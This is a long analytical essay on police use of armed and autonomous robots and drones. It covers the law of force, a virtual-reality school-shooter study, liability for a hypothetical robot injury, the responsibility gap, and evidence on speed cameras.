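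Federal law is another obstacle, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems. A 2018 statute prohibits flying a drone with a "dangerous weapon", defined as one that can readily cause death or serious injury, unless the Federal Aviation Administration authorises it. Matthew Guariglia, an analyst at the digital-rights group EFF, told 404 Media that he didn't see how arming police drones could be legal. An agency could, however, argue that pepper spray falls outside the statute's definition, or apply to the FAA for authorisation.

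The Policing Project, a centre at New York University, wants legislators to impose a moratorium instead. Under it, agencies could not arm robots for use against people, use robots in ways likely to injure someone, or use them to threaten someone physically. Banning threats would stop an agency from pointing an armed robot at a crowd and claiming it had used no force. The moratorium would probably still allow a robot to take a weapon out of someone's hand if this was unlikely to cause injury.

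### Shock drones and school drones

Axon proposed its Taser drone in June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The drones would have waited inside schools and other buildings, and a human operator would have decided whether to fire. A few weeks earlier, Axon's own ethics board had voted 8 to 4 against even a limited trial with police. Nine members resigned after the announcement, including Barry Friedman, a co-author of the Isaacs paper, and Danielle Citron, the law professor who wrote *Technological Due Process*. They doubted the drones could solve the problem of mass shootings and objected to the constant surveillance the system would need. Axon paused the project.

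The company kept pursuing the idea, and by 2023 it had bought a firm whose drone can carry what the firm calls a "sound distraction system", which sets off up to five blasts at 165 decibels. Isaacs and colleagues compare this with about 140 decibels for a handgun. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so a gap of 25 decibels means roughly 300 times the sound intensity, if both figures refer to the same distance. A blast that loud could damage someone's hearing.

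Skydio, which makes many American police drones, promised in 2020 not to put weapons on them. In June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said the company had "gotten some things wrong" and that customers should decide. He was answering a question about the military, so his remarks don't show that Skydio plans to arm police drones. EFF nevertheless reads them as a sign that the company won't restrict its customers. It argues that companies' own commitments, which they can drop, currently do more than laws to keep American police drones unarmed.

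EFF also reports that the company Campus Guardian Angel planned tests in Georgia and Florida in autumn 2026 of drones meant to stop school shooters. The drones would distract the attacker, crash into them or shoot irritants. The company has said that its own pilots would fly the drones from a control centre in Texas, so an employee of a private company, possibly a thousand kilometres away, would decide whether to use force on someone in a school.

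Drones kept inside a building are meant to reach an attacker before the police do. EFF objects that the public demonstrations show drones crashing into stationary mannequins in controlled conditions. An attacker who shoots at a small moving drone might hit people fleeing behind it. A pilot could also strike a bystander, or a teacher who has just taken the gun away. These objections don't prove that the drones would fail, but a convincing test would need moving people, some of them innocent and some holding objects that look like guns.

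### A simulated school shooting

McClurg (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, tested a related idea with an unarmed ground robot. He and his co-author, Alan Wagner, asked men at a university to play a school shooter in a virtual copy of Columbine High School, where two students carried out a massacre in 1999. Participants had five minutes to shoot as many simulated students and teachers as they could. The researchers recruited only men because nearly all school shooters are male. The participants' average age was 23.5.

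Two robots, one on each floor, tried to get in the way. Cameras supplied the shooter's position, and software predicted where he would be five seconds later. In the "aggressive" conditions, the robot raced to that point. In the "passive" condition, it followed five metres away. Of 172 participants, 22 did not finish, mostly because they felt unwell or distressed. That left 150, or 30 in each group:

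| Condition | Average number of victims | Change from no robot |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | 35.2 | |
| Aggressive, no other distraction | 32.1 | −9% |
| Aggressive, with lights and siren | 29.2 | −17% |
| Aggressive, with lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 | −47% |
| Passive, with lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 | −30% |

Smoke made the largest difference. Adding it to an aggressive robot with lights and a siren reduced the average number of victims by about ten. This result held up after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, since a study that tests many is likely to find a few effects by chance. Neither adding only lights and a siren nor choosing the aggressive approach over the passive one had a clear effect.

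All the robot groups together averaged 26.2 victims, a quarter fewer than the group without robots. If robots had no effect, the probability of a difference at least that large would be 0.8 per cent before the correction and 5.7 per cent after it, just above the usual limit of 5 per cent. The experiment is good evidence that a robot with smoke helps in this simulation and weaker evidence that robots help in general. It doesn't show that the smoke has to come from a robot, because no group faced smoke from machines in the ceiling.

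The comparison has another possible weakness. McClurg says the group without robots came from a previous study, but he also counts it among the 150 participants assigned at random. If those 30 men took part earlier, something other than the robots could explain part of the difference. This doesn't affect the comparisons between robots.

The simulation left out much of what could go wrong in a school. The robots always knew where the shooter was, and their sensors and motors worked perfectly. The simulated students followed simple rules, hiding three times in four and fleeing otherwise. McClurg leaves the question of whether smoke would slow their escape to future work. Smoke might also hinder police or paramedics. A real attacker who had read about the robots could ignore them or shoot them first.

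In earlier work, McClurg and Wagner found that role-players resembled real school shooters in shots fired, accuracy and number of victims. This gives some support for using role-players, but it can't show how a real shooter would react to a robot, because no real shooter has encountered one.

In the researchers' plan, a school alarm or emergency staff would activate the robot, which would find and approach the person without further approval. It would carry no weapon, though smoke can still hurt people in a crowded corridor. The plan depends on the system identifying the right person. A false gun alert like the one at Kenwood High School, where a teenager was holding a bag of crisps, would send the robot after someone unarmed.

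### Tear gas from the air and a turret in Hebron

Outside the United States, security forces have used armed drones on crowds. During protests along the Gaza border fence in spring 2018, Israeli forces dropped tear gas on Palestinian demonstrators from drones. In India, by 2015, police in Lucknow had bought five drones designed to spray pepper. In February 2024, police in the state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers trying to march to Delhi. Some farmers flew kites to bring the drones down. In both Gaza and Haryana, crews on the ground controlled the drones and released the gas.

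An operator using tear gas on a crowd chooses an area and largely doesn't identify individuals, so the gas affects stone-throwers, reporters and people trying to leave. A drone could allow more careful use, because its crew can see from above which exits are open. But it can also release gas far behind the front of a crowd, where people may be peaceful and have no warning. A solid canister dropped from 30 metres would reach the ground at nearly 90 km/h, ignoring air resistance, and the operator can't be sure that nobody will step underneath.

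In 2022 the Israeli army installed a remote-controlled turret above a checkpoint in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. The turret, which uses technology from the Israeli company Smart Shooter, could fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. The army described it as a trial for dispersing crowds. Software tracks a target while a soldier controls the weapon. In Smart Shooter's aiming systems generally, a person selects the target and authorises the shot, and the computer can time the shot to hit the target.

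The turret does not use force autonomously, because a soldier selects the target. But a few seconds can pass between the soldier's approval and the shot, and in that time a person may raise their hands or a child may run past. Whether the soldier can still cancel the shot matters more than whether the system is marketed as "human in the loop". The turret also stays in one place for months, so people walking to work or school have to pass under a weapon aimed by someone they can't see or talk to.

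Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) warns that fully autonomous weapons would struggle to tell peaceful protesters from violent ones, and that the threat of their use could frighten people away from demonstrations. People who see a turret or an armed drone usually cannot tell how much of it is automatic, so it may deter peaceful protesters about as much when a soldier controls it.

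### Necessity, proportionality and precaution

The main international standards on police use of force are the 1990 UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms. They are not a treaty, but courts and human-rights bodies use them to interpret the right to life. In 2020, the UN human rights office added guidance on less-lethal weapons such as tear gas, electric-shock devices and baton rounds.

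Necessity requires officers to try non-violent methods first, as far as possible, and to use no more force than the situation calls for. They may fire guns at people only for a few purposes, such as defending someone against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They may intentionally kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. To apply the rule, an officer has to predict what the person will do next and what would happen if the police waited or talked. Whether force is necessary can change within a second, so the officer has to keep reassessing it.

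Judging whether force is proportionate means comparing the harm it would cause with the harm it would prevent. An electric shock might be necessary to stop a fleeing shoplifter but still be disproportionate to the theft of a shirt. The comparison requires some idea of the likely injury, which is greater if the person is pregnant or standing on a balcony.

Precaution requires police commanders to plan an operation so that force is less likely and injuries are less severe, for instance by bringing a negotiator and having an ambulance nearby. If an agency could also have loaded something less harmful but sends a robot carrying only explosives, it has failed this test before the operator makes any decision.

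The Basic Principles also require officers to identify themselves, warn before shooting and give the person enough time to respond, unless that would be too dangerous or clearly pointless. A robot can play the warning, but someone who is deaf or drunk, or who doesn't speak the language, may not respond. Officers must also make sure that anyone injured gets medical help as soon as possible, but that help will take longer to arrive when the nearest officer is behind cover two streets away.

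The 2020 guidance applies these tests to particular weapons. For example, officers should generally aim baton rounds at the lower abdomen or legs of a violent individual, and only when there is an imminent threat of injury. That rules out firing them into a crowd from a turret merely to clear a street. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned that officers may rely on the label "less lethal" and fail to check whether the level of force is justified, as Common Dreams (2014) reported. North Dakota's law makes that mistake more likely because it distinguishes only between lethal and other weapons.

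American constitutional law is more permissive. Under *Graham v. Connor* (1989), courts ask whether the force was reasonable from the perspective of a "reasonable officer on the scene". They consider how serious the suspected crime was and whether the person posed an immediate threat, resisted or fled. Officers don't have to choose the least harmful option, and courts allow for split-second decisions under pressure.

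A drone operator is not on the scene and usually has more than a split second to decide whether to use force. Isaacs and colleagues point out that police policies and training assume that an officer deciding on force is there in person and may fear for their own safety. A court could reasonably expect more patience from an operator in a control room. But the operator sees only what the camera shows, and the police might argue that a poor picture excuses a mistake. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court held that judges must consider the whole encounter, not just the moment of danger. A court could therefore examine the earlier decision to send an armed robot.

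The philosopher Ryan Jenkins said in Marketplace's *Real-world RoboCop* that the argument for lethal force is much weaker, and perhaps disappears, when only a robot is threatened. For example, if a man with a knife in a closed garage runs at an officer three metres away, she may have to shoot to save her life. If she is outside and a drone is in the garage instead, he can at worst damage the drone. But if a child is also in the garage, there is still a threat to life, even if the officer is safe.

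### Could software make the decision?

Heyns (2016), in *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems*, argued that weapons without meaningful human control should have no role in policing. He thought the objection was stronger in policing than in war. Soldiers may often attack people for being enemy fighters, but police have a duty to protect the public, including the suspect, and must judge what that person is doing. Heyns did not oppose all automation, but he wrote that human operators should meet a higher standard of responsibility when a machine gives them more control over the force used.

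In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!* (2016), the roboticist and philosopher Peter Asaro considers whether designers should let law-enforcement robots use force at all. Engineers can already build a machine that aims and fires with some accuracy, but it is much harder to build one that recognises when force is necessary, because that depends on what a person intends and is able to do. Software might learn to recognise raised hands, but someone can also surrender by lying down, dropping a bag or standing still.

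Human Rights Watch adds that people may behave differently in front of a machine. Someone who doesn't know how to surrender to a robot might freeze or panic, and the software could classify this as a threat. Human Rights Watch is not neutral, since it helped to found a campaign for a treaty against such weapons, but the problem is real for any system trained on people's reactions to human officers.

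Its claim that software will probably never interpret people as well as people do is less secure, because image recognition has improved quickly and officers make terrible mistakes too. Measuring the machine's errors is a more lasting problem. Staff training phone-detection software can label a photograph by looking for a phone. Nobody can label a video "force was necessary" with the same confidence, because nobody knows whether a man the police shot would have put down his knife ten seconds later. Software trained instead to copy officers' past decisions would also copy their mistakes.

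Human Rights Watch also raises an objection that better software would not answer. It argues that a machine violates human dignity when it reduces a person to data points and kills without understanding the value of a life. Someone who cares only about the number of wrongful deaths would still choose a robot if it made half as many fatal mistakes as officers do. The dispute is then about whether people are entitled to have a human make that decision, even if a machine would make it more accurately. Aziz Huq's preference for well-tested machine decisions is easier to accept for a parking fine, which a court can reverse, than for a shooting.

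Supporters of armed robots point out that a robot has no life to protect. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that a machine in war doesn't have to shoot first to save itself and feels no fear or anger. *Policing Police Robots* likewise says that suspects may suffer fewer injuries if robots help with searches and arrests. A robot can stand in a doorway for three hours while a negotiator talks through its speaker.

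That is a good argument for sending a machine, but hardly for letting it fire by itself. A remote-controlled robot can wait just as long with its operator just as safe, and the wait gives the operator time to decide whether to fire.

Autonomy has a clearer advantage when people could die during a delay. In McClurg's simulation without robots, participants shot someone every 8.5 seconds on average, so if an operator needed ten seconds to confirm the target, about one more person would be shot. But the software would also attack some people by mistake. False gun alerts are far more common than school shootings, so even a machine that rarely mistakes an innocent person for an attacker could injure more people than it would save by acting ten seconds sooner. An agency might accept that risk if the robot used smoke or a siren, but a robot with a gun would need an extraordinarily low error rate,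 which is almost impossible to demonstrate in advance because real attacks are so rare.

### Does distance reduce force?

People also disagree about remote-controlled weapons. *Global Perspectives on Addressing Police Misconduct with Robocops* (2026) argues that fewer face-to-face encounters are the key to reducing police misconduct, and that robots can help if the law regulates them properly. An officer who isn't afraid may make better decisions. Keeping officers at a distance can also make milder weapons possible. Isaacs and colleagues explain that an officer often can't use a Taser on an armed person because she would have to get too close, but a robot could.

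Guariglia, however, told 404 Media that officers already use force too readily on people standing in front of them, and that it would become "so much easier" if they only had to press a button. Isaacs and colleagues note that operators may come to see a person on a screen as a thing. Officers watching the same video might also each feel less responsible for what happens, although they might equally calm one another down. Isaacs and colleagues call for more research on this.

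Both sides could be right, because they are partly talking about different numbers:

uses of force = number of incidents with an armed officer or robot × share of those incidents in which police use force

Suppose, with invented figures, that officers in a city attend 100 dangerous standoffs a year and use force in 20 of them. The city then buys armed drones, whose operators are calmer and use force in only 10 per cent of incidents. If police fly the drones only to the same 100 standoffs, uses of force fall from 20 to 10. If police also send them to 200 less serious incidents because they are convenient, and use force at the same rate there, uses of force rise from 20 to 30, though the force might be milder.

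Experience with Tasers suggests that this second effect deserves attention. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (2018), by Bocar Ba and Jeffrey Grogger, examines what happened after Chicago gave Tasers to patrol officers in 2010. Taser use rose sharply at first, and officers cut back only a little on other kinds of force. After retraining, they substituted Tasers for other force more often. Fewer officers were hurt, but injuries to civilians did not fall, and the researchers found no evidence that police fired their guns less. An officer must stand near a person to use a Taser, so the effects of using drones could be better or worse.

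A city could limit the second effect by restricting armed robots to a short list of emergencies and publishing a record of every flight, including those that ended without force. If it publishes only the number of shocks, readers can't tell whether operators who fired ten times held back in 290 other incidents or fired every time they sent the drone. The record should also include what the police would otherwise have done, because a Taser drone is an improvement for the person in the garage if it replaces a rifle team, but not if it replaces a conversation.

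## Who answers when no human decided

When a police officer injures the wrong person, the victim's lawyer can start with the officer's decision. If a machine chose the person and used force by itself, the lawyer has to find someone whose earlier decision made the injury possible.

Suppose a city leases a wheeled patrol robot that compares faces with a list of wanted people and can hold a suspect by the wrist until police arrive. One night the software mistakes Tom, a passer-by, for a man on the list. The robot blocks his way, closes its gripper on his wrist and breaks it. An officer frees him eleven minutes later. Nobody approved the stop. An officer at headquarters is supposed to supervise this robot and nine others, but her screen showed the stop only after the gripper had closed. One company built the robot, and another supplied the face-matching software.

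A robot making an arrest on its own is a hypothetical case. Isaacs and colleagues surveyed police robots in 2023 and found that they could help officers make arrests but didn't make them independently.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they could control. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual largely determines who had control. The owner is responsible if a candle burns down a house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles don't normally explode.

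A machine that keeps learning after it is sold may do things its manual doesn't describe. Matthias imagines a robot pet that discovers it can save battery power by galloping, then runs into a small child. The manufacturer didn't program the gallop, and the parents couldn't foresee it. He uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, in which nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible.

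In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would normally be a war crime. He thought it unfair to blame the programmers for choices they couldn't predict, since they built the weapon to make its own. The commander who sent it didn't control those choices either, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because it must be possible to hold someone responsible for wrongful deaths in war.

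Both arguments rest on unpredictability, but much about Tom's injury may have been predictable. Suppose tests had shown that one stop in 500 would catch the wrong person, and the robot makes 1,000 stops a year. The police chief couldn't know that Tom would be a victim, but she could expect about two victims a year. If she deployed the robot anyway, she is responsible for accepting that risk. Matthias treats this kind of responsibility as separate, granting that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a self-learning lift without disclosing its dangers, even if it isn't responsible for a particular thing the lift learned to do.

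The case for a responsibility gap is stronger when the injury is of a kind that no test revealed. If the robot had learned on patrol to finish stops faster by pinning people against walls, nobody could have predicted the resulting injuries from its known error rate. A police force could avoid much of this problem by using only robots that don't learn in service and by testing each software update before installing it.

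In *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, Sinclair (2018) quotes the view, from the literature on military robots, that whoever decides to use a fully autonomous robot should remain accountable to its innocent victims, however good the programming was.

### Punishment and scapegoats

Tom may want money for his injury and may also want to see someone punished. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) argues that the law can arrange compensation much more easily than punishment. It can require a company or agency to pay without proof of fault (strict liability) or set up an insurance fund. Punishment normally requires that a person intended the harm or was reckless or grossly negligent.

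Nobody in Tom's case clearly meets that test. Each programmer contributed a small part of the software, and the supervising officer did nothing to initiate the stop. The police chief could face a criminal charge if, say, she knew the robot had already broken two wrists and kept it on patrol. If no one did anything like that, the case leaves what Danaher calls a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but no one deserves punishment.

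Danaher concedes that in such a case no guilty person escapes punishment, but he worries that people will punish a scapegoat or lose trust in the courts. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) summarises two replies. Kraaijeveld thinks people can control their desire for retribution, and Sætra thinks a clash between that desire and the law is dangerous only if it destabilises institutions.

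A robot's design may also affect whom people blame. Danaher cites experiments in which people held robots more responsible when the robots were more autonomous or looked more human. He warns that manufacturers could exploit this to deflect blame. A police force with a humanoid robot could do the same.

Some writers would borrow the military rule that commanders answer for their troops. Danaher discusses this rule for the managers of robot companies, though it seems to fit a police chief better. But the rule can punish people for crimes they didn't know about. Many think this happened to Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whose communications had broken down when his troops committed the Second World War crimes for which the United States executed him.

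In practice, blame may fall on someone much more junior. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how a person close to an automated system can be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, the person in Elish's cases absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez had been looking at her phone, but the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers. The car's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her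 as a pedestrian.

The officer at headquarters saw the stop only after Tom was injured, so she had far less control than Vasquez. If the department's policy names the officer as the robot's supervisor, an internal inquiry could still blame her for failing to watch ten screens at once.

### The officer and the city in an American court

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people "deflationists" if they believe that existing institutions can handle the uncertainty such machines create. American civil-rights law gives some reason to doubt this. Tom would probably sue under Section 1983, a federal statute that makes a "person" liable for violating someone's constitutional rights while acting with state authority. The robot isn't a person in this sense, so he would have to sue a human or a city.

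The supervising officer is a poor choice of defendant. Under *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), officials are liable only for their own misconduct, so she wouldn't be liable for the robot's mistake alone, even if a court regarded it as her subordinate. Tom would have to show that she did something wrong herself, such as ignoring a fault warning.

He also has to show that the police seized him intentionally. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), police had parked a lorry across a road, and a fleeing driver crashed into it and died. The Supreme Court held that this was a seizure because the police had put the lorry there to stop him. It said that if a parked police car's brake slipped and the car pinned a passer-by against a wall, the passer-by could probably sue for an ordinary civil wrong, but not for an unconstitutional seizure.

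Tom's robot resembles the roadblock if the police set it up to hold people whose faces matched the list. The wrong match doesn't change that, because the Court added that police can seize a person they have mistaken for someone else. If the robot's brakes had failed and it had crushed him as it passed, it would resemble the slipping car. The city therefore has a reason to call the injury a malfunction, while the manufacturer has a reason to insist that the robot did what the police configured it to do.

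If Tom sues an individual official, the official can claim qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated a "clearly established" right. Courts read this standard narrowly, as Isaacs and colleagues illustrate with a case about a police dog. An earlier ruling had established that officers may not release a dog on a suspect who is lying down, but a court found that this did not clearly forbid releasing one on a man who was sitting with his arms raised. Tom is unlikely to find a close enough ruling about a robot's gripper. Since *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), courts may dismiss a claim on this ground without deciding whether the conduct was unconstitutional, so the next victim could face the same obstacle.

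Tom would do better to sue the city. Courts in many states treat a police department as part of the city, so suing the department in effect means suing the city. The Supreme Court held in *Owen v. City of Independence* (1980) that cities don't have qualified immunity. But under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, so having employed the wrongdoer isn't enough.

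Automation might help Tom here. When an officer makes a bad stop, the city can say that she departed from its policy, but a robot applies the same settings on every patrol. If the police department approved a rule that the robot hold anyone whose match score exceeds 0.8, Tom can argue that this rule was the city's policy and led directly to his injury.

The city would argue that it had a lawful policy of detaining wanted people and never chose to detain innocent ones. Under *Board of County Commissioners of Bryan County v. Brown* (1997), Tom would have to show deliberate indifference, meaning officials disregarded a known or obvious risk. A test report that predicted wrong stops would be strong evidence of this, which could give a city a reason not to commission one.

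State-law claims don't require a constitutional violation, but they have other limits. Texas lets people sue a city over injuries from motor-driven equipment, which seems to include the robot. But the claimant must show that an employee's wrongful act or negligence caused the injury and that the employee would be personally liable. The law also excludes claims for battery and false imprisonment, and it caps damages against a city at $250,000 per person.

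Tom would have a stronger negligence claim if an employee had sent the robot somewhere obviously unsuitable. Isaacs and colleagues give the example of New York's patrol robot, which weighed nearly 400 pounds and worked in a crowded subway station with narrow platforms and deep tracks.

### The manufacturer and the software supplier

With so many obstacles to suing the police, Isaacs and colleagues expect lawsuits to focus on the companies. They would divide liability according to what went wrong:

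| What happened | Who should pay, on their proposal |
|---|---|
| Police deliberately used a working robot to do something wrongful | The police, and sometimes also the manufacturer if it should have built in a lock against such use |
| The robot malfunctioned during a proper task | Presumably the manufacturer, unless the police used the robot for something it wasn't designed for or in an especially risky place |
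| The robot completed a proper task in a harmful way that nobody predicted | Perhaps both |

Tom's injury fits the middle row if the gripper was faulty. If the gripper worked normally and the face-matching software made one of its expected mistakes, the case is closer to the last row, because the task was proper and the police had left the robot to do it unsupervised.

For self-driving cars, many lawyers would shift liability from the driver to the manufacturer as the car does more of the driving. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that police, by contrast, should become more liable as their robots become more autonomous. They argue that no one has shown that robots can judge people's behaviour better than officers can, and that the law should discourage police from automating such judgments. This argument would be weaker for any task at which a machine demonstrably makes fewer mistakes than officers.

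In many American states, a person who claims that a product's design was defective has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. For the gripper, Tom's expert might propose a spring that releases before a bone breaks. An alternative is harder to propose for the software, because every face-matching program makes some mistakes. The software's supplier could also point to a manual warning that a match is only a lead and that a person must confirm it. On Matthias's account of manuals, that warning moves responsibility to the police.

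The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes such claims easier. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Tom would have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. He could claim against the robot's manufacturer and, if the face-matching software was defective, against the software's supplier too.

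A court can order the companies to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if they refuse. It can also presume a defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and Tom shows that it is likely. The directive also partly addresses Matthias's robot pet, because a court must consider how a product's ability to learn after its sale affects its safety. Manufacturers remain liable for defects caused by later software updates under their control.

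However, the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, not the eleven minutes for which Tom lost his freedom. It also doesn't make the police liable for merely using a defective robot. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people prove fault by the users of AI systems as well as their makers. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Claims against police forces therefore still depend on national law.

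Some countries already make the police pay without proof of fault. In the *Lecomte* case of 1949, France's highest administrative court awarded compensation for the death of a man hit by a ricocheting police bullet while sitting outside his bar. The court limited this rule to bystanders and to weapons that create exceptional risks. A police force in the EU would also struggle to defend Tom's stop as lawful, because the AI Act forbids decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on live face recognition in public places.

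### Contracts, code and logs

Tom has no say in the city's contract with the robot's supplier, but its terms can affect how the robot behaves. If the city pays for each arrest, the supplier earns more when the software accepts weaker matches. California bars agencies from paying traffic-camera suppliers by the number of tickets or as a share of the revenue, but Rockland County in New York pays its school-bus camera supplier a share of the revenue. A flat fee removes the direct reward for each ticket, although a supplier that wants its contract renewed may still want to show plenty of results.

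The contract also determines how the city and supplier share the cost of a claim. Suppose the city pays 90,000 dollars a year for the robot and has agreed that the supplier will never owe it more than one year's fee. If the city settles with Tom for 600,000 dollars, it can recover at most 90,000 and must pay the rest itself. A city can avoid this by refusing to cap the supplier's liability for injuries, but the supplier would probably charge more.

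To win, Tom needs to find out why the robot stopped him, but the supplier may say that its code is a trade secret. American courts have handled such claims in different ways. In *State v. Chun* (2008), access to a breath-testing device's code allowed experts to find an error that could distort the result when a driver gave a third breath sample. New Jersey's highest court ordered a correction but accepted most of the device's results.

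In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers could not check the secret formula behind their performance scores. A federal judge let their due process claim go ahead but did not make the supplier reveal the formula. He reasoned that if a policy based on a secret formula was unfair, the remedy was to end the policy. By that logic, a city that can't explain why its robot stops people should not use it to stop them.

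The code might not help Tom much anyway. Matthias notes that a neural network contains no readable list of what it has learned, so an expert has to feed it examples and observe the results. Tom's lawyer would learn more by running the same version of the software on a few thousand faces. She would also need the robot's log for that night, with the image, the match score, the threshold, the force of the gripper and the name of whoever last changed the settings. If the supplier stores the logs and deletes them after 30 days, she has to demand them before then.

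### Proposals and their costs

The main proposals deal with different parts of Tom's problem.

| Proposal | What it would give Tom | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human decision for every interaction | A person who decided, or a clear breach of the rules | Staff to operate the robots |
| No-fault compensation fund | Money without a fight over immunity | A charge on every robot, and no finding about who was at fault |
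| Strict liability for the agency | Money from whoever chose to use the robot | Damages from public funds, and possibly fewer useful robots |
| Mandatory event logs | Evidence | Storage, and more records about bystanders |
| Independent investigation | An explanation | Specialist staff, and a long wait |

The Policing Project wants human operators to decide where a robot patrols and how it interacts with people, and wants the robot to record their commands automatically. The robot could still steer around obstacles by itself. Under this rule, the police would have broken the law as soon as the robot stopped Tom without an operator. The group also proposes letting victims of such a breach sue, or giving an independent body the power to compensate them. Tom could then win without proving a constitutional violation, as long as legislators also lifted any immunity that would block his claim.

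This rule removes much of the saving from automation, and it would probably prohibit the warnings that robots in Hangzhou give to individuals without human approval. It could also create a new crumple zone. If an operator has two seconds to approve each stop, she will be logged as the person responsible for mistakes she had no real chance to prevent. The log should therefore include what she could see and how long she had to decide.

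The Policing Project would also require suppliers to be able to disable robots that an agency uses unlawfully. That could have protected people after Tom, but it would let a private company, and possibly a hacker, switch off police equipment. *Robocops to the Rescue?* (Hamilton and Shackelford, 2025) has a broader proposal, listing 25 topics for a model law on police technology. A law that long would give legislators many more points to disagree about.

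Isaacs and colleagues model their compensation fund on the American scheme for vaccine injuries, which is funded by a tax on vaccines. Agencies and suppliers would pay a charge on each robot, set by regulators according to the robot's safety features and past claims. Because Tom would claim against the fund, not an officer, qualified immunity wouldn't apply. But regulators would have little data for setting the charge, with only a few robots of each kind in use. A supplier might also treat the charge as the price of injuring people, unless the charge rose steeply after each claim.

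Strict liability puts the cost directly on the agency. Sinclair proposes it for mistakes in which an autonomous police device uses lethal force, and legislators could extend it to injuries like Tom's. Its effect differs from that of a negligence rule, as an invented example shows. Twenty robots save a city 230,000 dollars a year. Without operators they injure two people a year, at a cost of 150,000 dollars each. Operators who approve every stop would cost 200,000 dollars and prevent 80 per cent of the harm. If the city chooses the cheapest way to run the robots, the yearly results are:

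| Rule | City hires operators? | City's costs | Victims' uncompensated losses | City's net gain from the robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city never pays | No | $0 | $300,000 | $230,000 |
| The city pays if it was negligent | Yes | $200,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| The city always pays | Yes | $260,000 | $0 | −$30,000 |

The example assumes that courts would consider it negligent to run the robots without operators. Negligence and strict liability then both make operators worthwhile, but only strict liability gives the city a financial reason to give up robots that cost more than they save. Giving them up could be a mistake if the robots also prevent crimes, because the city pays for every injury while most of the benefit of a prevented robbery goes to others.

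Police departments may also respond less to damages than this calculation assumes. Joanna Schwartz (2014), in *Police Indemnification*, found that governments paid about 99.98 per cent of the money that plaintiffs recovered in civil-rights cases against police. If that money comes from the city's general budget, the department that chose the robot may not bear the loss. Charging damages to the police budget would strengthen the incentive but could lead to cuts in other police services. Sinclair would also require robots to patrol with a human partner. That would probably have spared Tom most of his eleven minutes, but the city would save very little on patrol officers.

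Event logs are cheap compared with these measures, and most of the other proposals depend on them. Once its postponed duties take effect, the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically and agencies to keep the logs for at least six months. Tom would also need a right to obtain the log, and an outside body should hold a copy that neither the police nor the supplier can alter.

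An independent investigator could also protect the officer at headquarters. In the Tempe case, prosecutors convicted only the driver, but the NTSB also faulted Uber's management and Arizona's weak oversight of test cars. The NTSB doesn't decide who is liable, and its reports can't be used as evidence in American lawsuits for damages, which encourages witnesses to speak openly. A similar body for police robots would need the power to seize a robot and its logs before the supplier repairs it. It should also be separate from the ministry or city that bought the machine. The review of England's faulty motorway cameras lacked that separation because a director of the responsible ministry led it.

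Tom might wait a year or more for such a report and couldn't use it to win his case. A compensation fund or strict liability could pay his medical bills in the meantime.

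## Road safety, equal treatment and public acceptance

A city that had to pay for every injury its machines caused could still benefit overall if they prevented enough harm. Traffic cameras are the best place to look for that benefit, because researchers have studied them for decades. *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets* (Levinson, 2024) makes the case for them in Chicago, where crashes killed an average of 129 people a year between 2013 and 2022. Cameras that make drivers slow down should save some of those lives. They apply the same speed limit to every passing car, whoever is driving. Because the fine comes by post, they also avoid a roadside stop by an armed officer, which could turn violent.

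### Do cameras prevent crashes?

The most thorough review of speed cameras is fairly old. In *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* (2010), Wilson, Willis and colleagues examined 35 studies for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. Near the cameras, crashes fell by 8 to 49 per cent, and crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 11 to 44 per cent. Wilson and colleagues concluded that cameras are worthwhile, but they could not give one overall figure because the studies varied too much and many were too weak. Pilkington and Kinra had earlier reviewed 14 studies in *Effectiveness of speed cameras in preventing road traffic collisions and related casualties* (2005) and found an even wider range, from 5 to 69 per cent fewer collisions.

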